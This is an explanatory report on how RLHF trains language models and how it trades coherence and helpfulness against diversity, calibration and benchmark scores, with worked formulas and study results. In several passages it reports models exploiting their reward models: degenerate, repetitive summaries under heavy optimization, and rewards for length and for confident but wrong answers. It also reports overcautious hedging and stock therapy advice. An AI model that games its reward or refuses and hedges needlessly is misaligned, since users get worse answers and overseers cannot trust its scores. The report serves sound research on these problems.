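# How RLHF makes language model outputs more coherent, and what it costs in diversity, calibration and other properties

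## How RLHF works, and what coherence, calibration and diversity mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses, after the model has finished its general training on text. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses get high scores from the second model. The responses become easier to follow and keep closer to the request. They also become more alike, and the model's probabilities often no longer match how frequently it is right.

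Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to work from 2017 in which people chose between clips of computer agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied it to language models in 2019. OpenAI used it to train models to summarize text in 2020 and to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions in 2022. It trained ChatGPT the same way, with slight differences in data collection.

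### What a base model learns

A base model has one training task: given a stretch of text, predict the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often tens of thousands. At every position the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n) = p_\theta(w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

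Here $w_1$ is the first token, $w_n$ is the last, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the logarithm of this probability, averaged over a large body of text.

A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the text and running the model again. The rule for drawing tokens strongly affects the result. University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, shows three completions of "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the full distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". This example is exaggerated, but the vocabulary contains thousands of unsuitable tokens, and a long text gives many chances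 to draw one. Nucleus sampling at 0.9, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture".

Temperature, $t$, is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before a token is drawn. It raises each probability to the power $1/t$ and rescales the results to sum to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the likelier token approaches 1.

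Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is low when the distribution peaks on one token and high when the distribution is flat, as *Top-b* (2026) explains. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 choice has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A higher temperature raises the entropy of each draw, but it does not always make the whole text more varied. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes a toy language model in which raising the temperature at every step can lower the entropy of the complete text. This can happen because the choice of an early token affects how uncertain the later ones are.

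Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, and lower is better. *Discrete Diffusion Models for Language Generation* (2025) defines it as the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

A model that predicts text well is not necessarily a good assistant. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and then produced fragments about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, replied in two sentences with the name and the dates of Bush's two terms. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this problem an objective mismatch,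 because the model is trained to capture the statistics of text while the user has some goal of their own. For many tasks, such as writing a funny reply, developers cannot train directly on the user's goal because nobody can express it as a formula.

### The RLHF pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The model trains on example requests paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as before, though developers usually apply it only to the response. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples. After this stage, the model answers questions instead of extending them.

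SFT has limits that motivate the later stages of RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a next-token loss does not distinguish serious errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as picking a different synonym. The loss also pushes the model to put probability on every example in the data, including the poor ones.

The next stage is to collect human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI showed hired labelers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, on 73% of a subset of comparisons, so much of the disagreement probably reflects the difficulty of the task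 rather than careless work.

A reward model then learns from these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x, y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers train it under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

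The preferred response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores both responses equally, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

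Chaudhari and colleagues point out that training a reward model assumes that a numerical score can represent what users want and that a neural network can approximate that score. A single score also can't show that people disagree. If 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, the best-fitting reward model scores A about 0.4 points higher for everyone, including those who prefer B.

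Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in the early work, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changes the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The full objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

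Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the average reward of the responses that $\pi$ writes. The second is a charge for departing from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

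In practice, the training program adds up these log-ratios token by token over each sampled response, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. A response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model receives a penalty of $2.3\beta$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective weighs departures from the reference model against reward. The objective's exact optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

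The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how far training moves the model from the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters from the same starting point against the same reward model. The final KL divergence from the SFT model was 3.8 with $\beta$ at 0.10, 9.4 with $\beta$ at 0.07, and 19.0 with $\beta$ at 0.05. A divergence of 19 means that a typical summary from the trained model is more than a hundred million times as probable as it was under the SFT model. Over a summary of 48 tokens, the longest the task allowed, that is a factor of about 1.5 per token.

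Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text. It also acts as an entropy bonus, which deters the model from "collapsing to a single mode". Researchers therefore knew early on that the method could reduce variety, and the objective already included a partial defence against this.

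SFT shows the model a particular response and raises the probability of each token in it. RLHF instead trains the model on judgements of complete responses that it wrote itself. These judgements can be negative, so the model also learns what to avoid. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers keep updating the preference data and reward models in production, and RLHF is closer to a continuing process than a single pass.

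### DPO, RLVR and the loose use of "RLHF"

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It takes the reward model's loss and replaces $r(x, y)$ with $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, so the language model serves as its own reward model. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. Both probabilities can fall, as long as the rejected response's falls proportionally more.

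Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a check. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all primes below 20. A response that ends in 77 gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. For code, the program must pass a set of tests. Such a reward is much harder to exploit than a learned one, and many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert reports one case where his team measured the penalty's effect while training an agent to use a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on no penalty ($\beta = 0$).

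These distinctions matter because researchers use the word "RLHF" loosely. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares base models with "RLHF models", including Tülu 2, which Lambert lists among the early successes of DPO. Released models also usually combine several training methods. The Tülu 3 recipe, for example, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. Comparing a base model with its released version therefore measures the combined effect of all the stages and cannot by itself isolate the effect of RLHF.

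### Three senses of coherence

In one sense, a response is coherent if it reads well on its own. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries for this on a seven-point scale. A 1 meant that the summary was impossible to understand, a 4 that mistakes or confusing phrasing made it a bit hard to understand, and a 7 that it was perfectly clear. The instructions put clarity ahead of correct grammar. Labelers rated accuracy on a separate scale, so a clear but entirely false summary could score 7 for coherence and 1 for accuracy.

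In one sense, a long text is coherent if it holds together from start to finish. A story can fail at this even if every paragraph reads well, for example if the detective's name changes halfway through and the murder is never solved. Li and colleagues ask how a model produces long responses that are coherent in this sense. They argue that base models are weak at it because they rely heavily on the most recent text, and one badly chosen token can derail the rest.

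Philosophers and statisticians use "coherence" differently, to mean that answers or probabilities agree with one another. A model is incoherent in this sense if it puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, or if it answers that Anna is older than Ben and, when the question is reversed, that Ben is older than Anna. This report is mainly about readability and staying on track, and a model can become more readable without its answers becoming more consistent.

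### Calibration and diversity

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and is 80% confident in each answer. It is well calibrated if about 80 of the answers are correct, and overconfident if only 55 are. The model may state its confidence, as when it writes "I am 80% sure", or imply it, as when it assigns 80% probability to option B in a multiple-choice question. Its stated and implied confidence may differ.

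Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets 60% of questions right and is 60% confident in every answer is well calibrated. A model that gets 90% right and is 99% confident in every answer is more accurate but less well calibrated. Researchers often summarize the gap between confidence and accuracy as one number, the expected calibration error.

Diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. A model asked ten times to name a kitten shows no diversity if it suggests Luna every time, and a lot if it suggests ten different names. Outputs can also be alike across different prompts, as when every short story opens with rain on a window.

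Whether two responses count as different depends on what one compares. They can give the same advice with hardly any phrases in common, or reach opposite conclusions in much the same words. Even two measures of wording can disagree. When Li and colleagues adjusted the sampling settings so that a base model and an RLHF model used a similar variety of short phrases, the RLHF model's responses to a given prompt still had many more long passages in common, which a count of distinct phrases alone would have missed.

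### How the properties come apart

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia 100 times and replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney" every time. A labeler would rate the sentence as fully coherent, but the samples have no diversity, and the model behaves as if it were certain of a wrong answer. If it replied "Canberra" every time instead, coherence and diversity would be the same, but its certainty would be justified. Calibration has to be measured over many questions. If the model gives the same answer in every sample for each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, it behaves as if it were 100% certain but is right only 70% of the time. It is therefore overconfident by 30 percentage points, which a reader could not tell from how well the answers are written.

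Other combinations are possible. A model that outputs random words is very diverse but incoherent. A model that answers Canberra in 70 of 100 samples and Sydney in the other 30 may be well calibrated, if its majority answer is right about 70% of the time over many such questions. But the variety in its answers isn't useful, because the question has only one right answer. For the kitten's name, the user mostly wants variety. So whether a loss of diversity does harm depends on the task.

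Sampling settings also affect diversity. Setting the temperature to 0 removes nearly all variety from repeated answers without any training. Stiennon and colleagues used this setting for every model in their final human evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures. Their ratings are good evidence about the quality of one summary per post, but they don't measure how much further summaries of the same post would have differed.

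The reward model doesn't measure diversity either, because it scores one response at a time. A hundred copies of a good answer get the same average reward as a hundred different answers of equal quality. It also doesn't directly reward accurate confidence, unless the labelers happened to prefer responses that admitted doubt. The KL penalty is the only part of the RLHF objective that discourages sameness, and it does this by keeping the model close to whatever variety the reference model already had.

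## Evidence that RLHF makes responses more coherent and helpful

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had people rate the coherence of summaries separately from their accuracy and completeness, which directly tests whether RLHF makes text more readable. They were also trying to fix an earlier problem. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers had preferred sentences copied whole from the source text, so the trained models learned to copy. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's blog post on the 2020 project, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, and discussed difficult cases with them in a shared chat room and on video calls.

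### Summaries of Reddit posts

People on Reddit often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million such posts and kept 123,169 with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships. The researchers fine-tuned base models on the posters' summaries to produce SFT baselines. They then trained reward models on the labelers' comparisons and ran reinforcement learning on models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

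Labelers compared each model's summary with the poster's own. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half of these comparisons. An SFT model with about 13 billion parameters won 43%, while the RLHF model with 1.3 billion won 61%, so RLHF improved quality on this task more than a tenfold increase in size did. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

The labelers used seven-point scales to rate each summary's coherence, accuracy, coverage (how much of the post's important information it includes) and overall quality. The RLHF models outscored the SFT models on all four, with the widest lead on coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the summaries written by the posters.

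Coherence had little room to improve, because every model already scored high on it. Stiennon and colleagues print the full ratings for three Reddit posts. The base model and the SFT model, both with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 7 for coherence on all three, while the RLHF model scored 7 twice and 6 once. Average coverage was 3.3 for the base model, 4.0 for the SFT model and 6.7 for the RLHF model. Three posts are too few for a reliable average, but they show how a poor summary can still be coherent. For a post about a mix-up over work schedules, the base model wrote "I royally screwed up and I don't know what to do," which is clear but leaves out nearly everything that happened.

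The test conditions also helped the baselines. All the models wrote at temperature 0, so the base models could not lose coherence by sampling an unlikely token. The base models also had examples of good summaries in their prompts, and a text of 48 tokens is too short to drift far off topic. The study is therefore strong evidence that RLHF made short texts more informative without making them harder to read, but weaker evidence that it made them easier to read.

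Tests of the reward model give some idea of what the training encouraged. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the first three sentences of a post above a shuffled copy 76% of the time. It scored a correct summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. So the reward depended on whether a text made sense. But it was oddly weak at penalizing repetition, scoring a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time.

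### Training too far against the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of models against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time to test how far they could optimize for its scores. Labelers compared the resulting summaries with the posters' own. The summaries improved at first, but with further training labelers liked them less while the reward model's scores kept rising. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

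OpenAI reported that human preference for the model's summaries peaked when their predicted reward was roughly at the 99th percentile of the posters' own summaries. The reward model was trained on few summaries that scored so high, so it had little basis for ranking them.

The most heavily trained model had a KL divergence of about 250 from the SFT model, compared with 18 for the final RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters and 14 for the one with 6.7 billion. If the divergence of 250 is spread evenly over 48 tokens, each token is typically about 180 times as probable as under the SFT model. The heavily trained model's summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Stiennon and colleagues print eight of this model's summaries, on subjects from a broken fridge to self-harm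 scars, and all eight contain the misspelt phrase "negatively effecting" and the word "dumbass". Extreme training made the summaries less coherent and more alike, although they still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

A simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-N sampling, involves no further training. The SFT model writes N summaries at a temperature of 0.7, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the SFT model is

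$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 3.2 for N = 64. When best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved further from the SFT model. The researchers also used best-of-N sampling to optimize ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner than with the learned reward models, and at a much lower level. Over-optimization therefore isn't peculiar to learned rewards, and the learned rewards withstood more of it than ROUGE did.

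### InstructGPT

Summaries are a narrow test. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, points out that they are much easier to evaluate than responses to general instructions. They are short, and bad ones are usually inaccurate or leave out important information.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to general instructions. They started from GPT-3, a family of base models from OpenAI, at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the SFT demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Of the prompts in the reward model's data, 46% asked for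 a piece of writing, 12% asked an open question and 11% asked for ideas.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples of instruction-following. They also preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The RLHF run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

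Ouyang and colleagues checked two possible sources of bias. Customers had written the test prompts for early instruction-following models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. The researchers also hired labelers who had produced none of the training data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of one small group.

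Some of the labelers' judgements concern staying on task, though they did not score coherence itself. InstructGPT attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a two-paragraph maximum, more often than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. In one example, a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the difference, but they didn't select among the outputs.

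In another test, labelers rated how well the 175-billion-parameter models continued a given passage. The SFT model had the lowest rating for continuity, so RLHF did better than SFT on a quality close to coherence. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the SFT model's continuations were very short or degenerate.

For the printed examples, Ouyang and colleagues sampled from InstructGPT at a temperature of 1 and from GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performed poorly at high temperatures. InstructGPT could write usable text without this sharpening of its distribution. Part of the improvement in coherence may therefore come from putting less probability on unlikely tokens, which lowering the temperature also does.

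### Anthropic's assistant

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes similar work at Anthropic, using models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two.

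The Anthropic models had no SFT on human demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers used context distillation, which trained the model to behave much as a base model does when its prompt contains example dialogues with a helpful assistant.

Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to this starting point, and liked them even more after Anthropic began collecting comparisons from its newest RLHF models and retraining about once a week. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, a model trained on a mixture that included these newer comparisons beat one trained only on the oldest. Crowdworkers also preferred the final model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues caution that this result may not carry over to real tasks.

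Over-optimization appeared here too. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one for reinforcement learning and kept the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the independent one. Larger reward models withstood more optimization than smaller ones.

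For much of the training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain therefore meant quadrupling the divergence. Bai and colleagues explain this by treating training as a small change of size $\epsilon$ to the model:

$$\Delta r \propto \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \propto \epsilon^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \Delta r \propto \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

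The reward rises in proportion to $\epsilon$ because the starting model was not already at a peak of the reward. KL divergence is zero at the starting model and cannot be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of $\epsilon$. Bai and colleagues suggest that while this relation holds, RLHF may be concentrating the model on part of its existing range of behaviour rather than teaching it new skills.

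The researchers also noticed that the outputs had become less varied. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the earlier models to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. To keep the new comparisons varied, the researchers collected them from several versions of the model at once.

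### The alignment tax

Training a model to follow instructions can make it worse at other tasks, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on standard benchmarks. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Task and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
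| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, BLEU measures overlap with reference translations, and higher is better for both. Although scores fell on some benchmarks, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70% after RLHF.

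SFT caused part of the tax. About four fifths of the loss on DROP had already appeared in the SFT model, as had about a third of the loss on SQuADv2 and a seventh on translation. These shares are approximate because reinforcement learning started from a different SFT model than the one in the table. The model in the table had trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, while the starting model had trained for 2, with 10% pretraining data mixed in.

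To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the reinforcement learning objective for ordinary next-token training on pretraining text:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the extra term. They used $\gamma = 27.8$ and $\beta = 0.02$. The last column of the table shows the results for this version, which they call InstructGPT. It recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation, surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but recovered little on DROP. Labelers liked its responses about as much as those of the version without the extra term.

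A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for the pretraining term. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times its usual value, the reward fell sharply and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover. One likely reason is that the penalty directly constrains the model only on responses to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining term directly constrains it on other kinds of text.

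Bai and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about the tax. RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of their small models but raised those of their two largest on every benchmark they tested except TriviaQA. They warned that their feedback came mostly from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models, which may have disadvantaged the small ones.

OpenAI's results do not show the alignment tax shrinking as models get larger. RLHF without pretraining data lowered SQuADv2 scores by 6.6 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 11.2 for the 6-billion-parameter model and 20.6 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The two teams used mostly different benchmarks: Anthropic's were largely multiple-choice, while OpenAI's largest losses came on tasks where the model had to write an answer in a particular format. Anthropic's reward model was also much larger. The size of the tax therefore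 depends on the task and the training recipe, and a larger model doesn't guarantee a smaller tax.

### Length and polish in human judgements

People may prefer a response because it is longer, even if it is no better. The labelers in the summarization study tended to prefer longer summaries, and the RLHF models came to write summaries of nearly the maximum length. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression, which predicts the winner of a comparison from the two models' identities and the lengths of their summaries. It can be written as:

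$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + c \log \frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the estimated strengths of the two models, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how much length affects the preference. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the formula gives the preference between the models without the effect of length.

Correcting for summary length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's win rate against the posters' summaries from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and SFT models of that size, and the RLHF model did better than the SFT model at every length. The correction may remove some real improvement, because a summary that covers more of the post usually needs more words.

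The reward model was more biased toward long summaries than human labelers were. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edited version was longer, labelers preferred it 89% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher equally often. When it was shorter, labelers preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model gives the language model an extra incentive to write at length.

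OpenAI also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, without training them on news summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality and 175 characters in length. Human-written reference summaries averaged 5.54 and 314 characters, and OpenAI ranked the RLHF summaries higher after correcting for length. The SFT model of the same size averaged 4.41 and 127 characters. An extra 100 characters was associated with an extra 0.38 points among the SFT model's summaries and 0.87 among the RLHF model's. At those rates, the 48-character difference between the two models accounts for between a fifth and a half of the RLHF model's lead.

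Polish is harder to correct for because it can't simply be counted. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The reward model had the same weakness. In one test pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a detailed explanation with subtle errors. The reward model scored the detailed response much higher. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, so the preference scores partly reflect what the crowdworkers noticed and cared about.

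Some of the improvements are in accuracy, not just style. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text, and Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated RLHF summaries higher for accuracy as well as coherence. But rewarding what judges prefer can also make a response less useful. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that nobody could predict it accurately and listed factors such as the density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

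### How much of the gain comes from supervised fine-tuning

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, says that SFT commonly teaches a model how to respond to instructions, while RLHF teaches it which responses are better. If so, some of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 comes from SFT.

These win rates can help separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT. InstructGPT won about 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model and 85% of those with GPT-3. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of 1.01 and 1.73 points. The 0.72-point difference is SFT's share, about two fifths of the total lead over GPT-3. This estimate is rough because win rates among several models don't always fit the formula. For example, InstructGPT beat a well-prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, about as often as it beat the SFT model. By that measure, SFT was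 little better than a good prompt, although Ouyang and colleagues ranked the SFT model above the prompted GPT-3.

The value of SFT also depends on its data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate GPT-3 models on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. The FLAN model won only 30% of comparisons with the SFT model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, and the T0 model won only 27%. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification, while customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

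In the summarization study, SFT helped less outside its training material. On news articles, the 6.7-billion-parameter base model, with good examples in its prompt, averaged 4.60 for overall quality. The SFT model, which had learned to imitate Reddit users, averaged 4.41, and the RLHF model averaged 5.25. The RLHF model started from that SFT model and trained only on Reddit posts, so its improvement must have come from the later stages. Anthropic's models are further evidence that RLHF can improve responses by itself, since they improved with no human demonstrations beyond those in the context distillation prompt.

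None of these experiments put as much human effort into SFT as into RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons, while their SFT models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. A fair test would have used the same hours to write high-quality summaries for SFT, but the researchers considered that too expensive. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on more than twice as many prompts as the SFT model had demonstrations for. Some of RLHF's advantage over SFT may therefore come from the additional human work.

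## How the reward and the KL penalty reshape a model's probabilities

At the optimum of the RLHF objective, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. This explains why RLHF both removes incoherent text and narrows the choice among good responses.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. As sums over its possible responses, the objective is:

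$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both terms are averages over the responses of $\pi$, so they fit under one sum. Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$,

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values do not generally sum to 1. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

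$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only at $\pi = \pi^*$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) takes this result from earlier work and builds DPO on it.

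At the optimum, every response to a given prompt has the same reward after the KL penalty is subtracted. A response with a higher reward has gained just enough probability for its larger penalty to cancel the extra reward. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses this property to test whether training has reached the optimum.

A very large $\beta$ leaves the model close to the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the model's probability concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference model can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so multiplying every reward and $\beta$ by 10 does not change the model's probabilities.

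### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses: a good one that the reference model often writes, a good one that it writes less often, a rambling one and an incoherent one. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 2.72, 2.46, 1.22 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.815, 0.246, 0.489 and 0.200, which sum to 1.75. Dividing each product by 1.75 gives the second row of the table.

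| | Good, common | Good, rarer | Rambling | Incoherent | Both good | Common to rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 3 : 1 |
| β = 1 | 46.6% | 14.1% | 27.9% | 11.4% | 60.7% | 3.3 : 1 |
| β = 0.3 | 73.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.8% | 91.4% | 4.2 : 1 |
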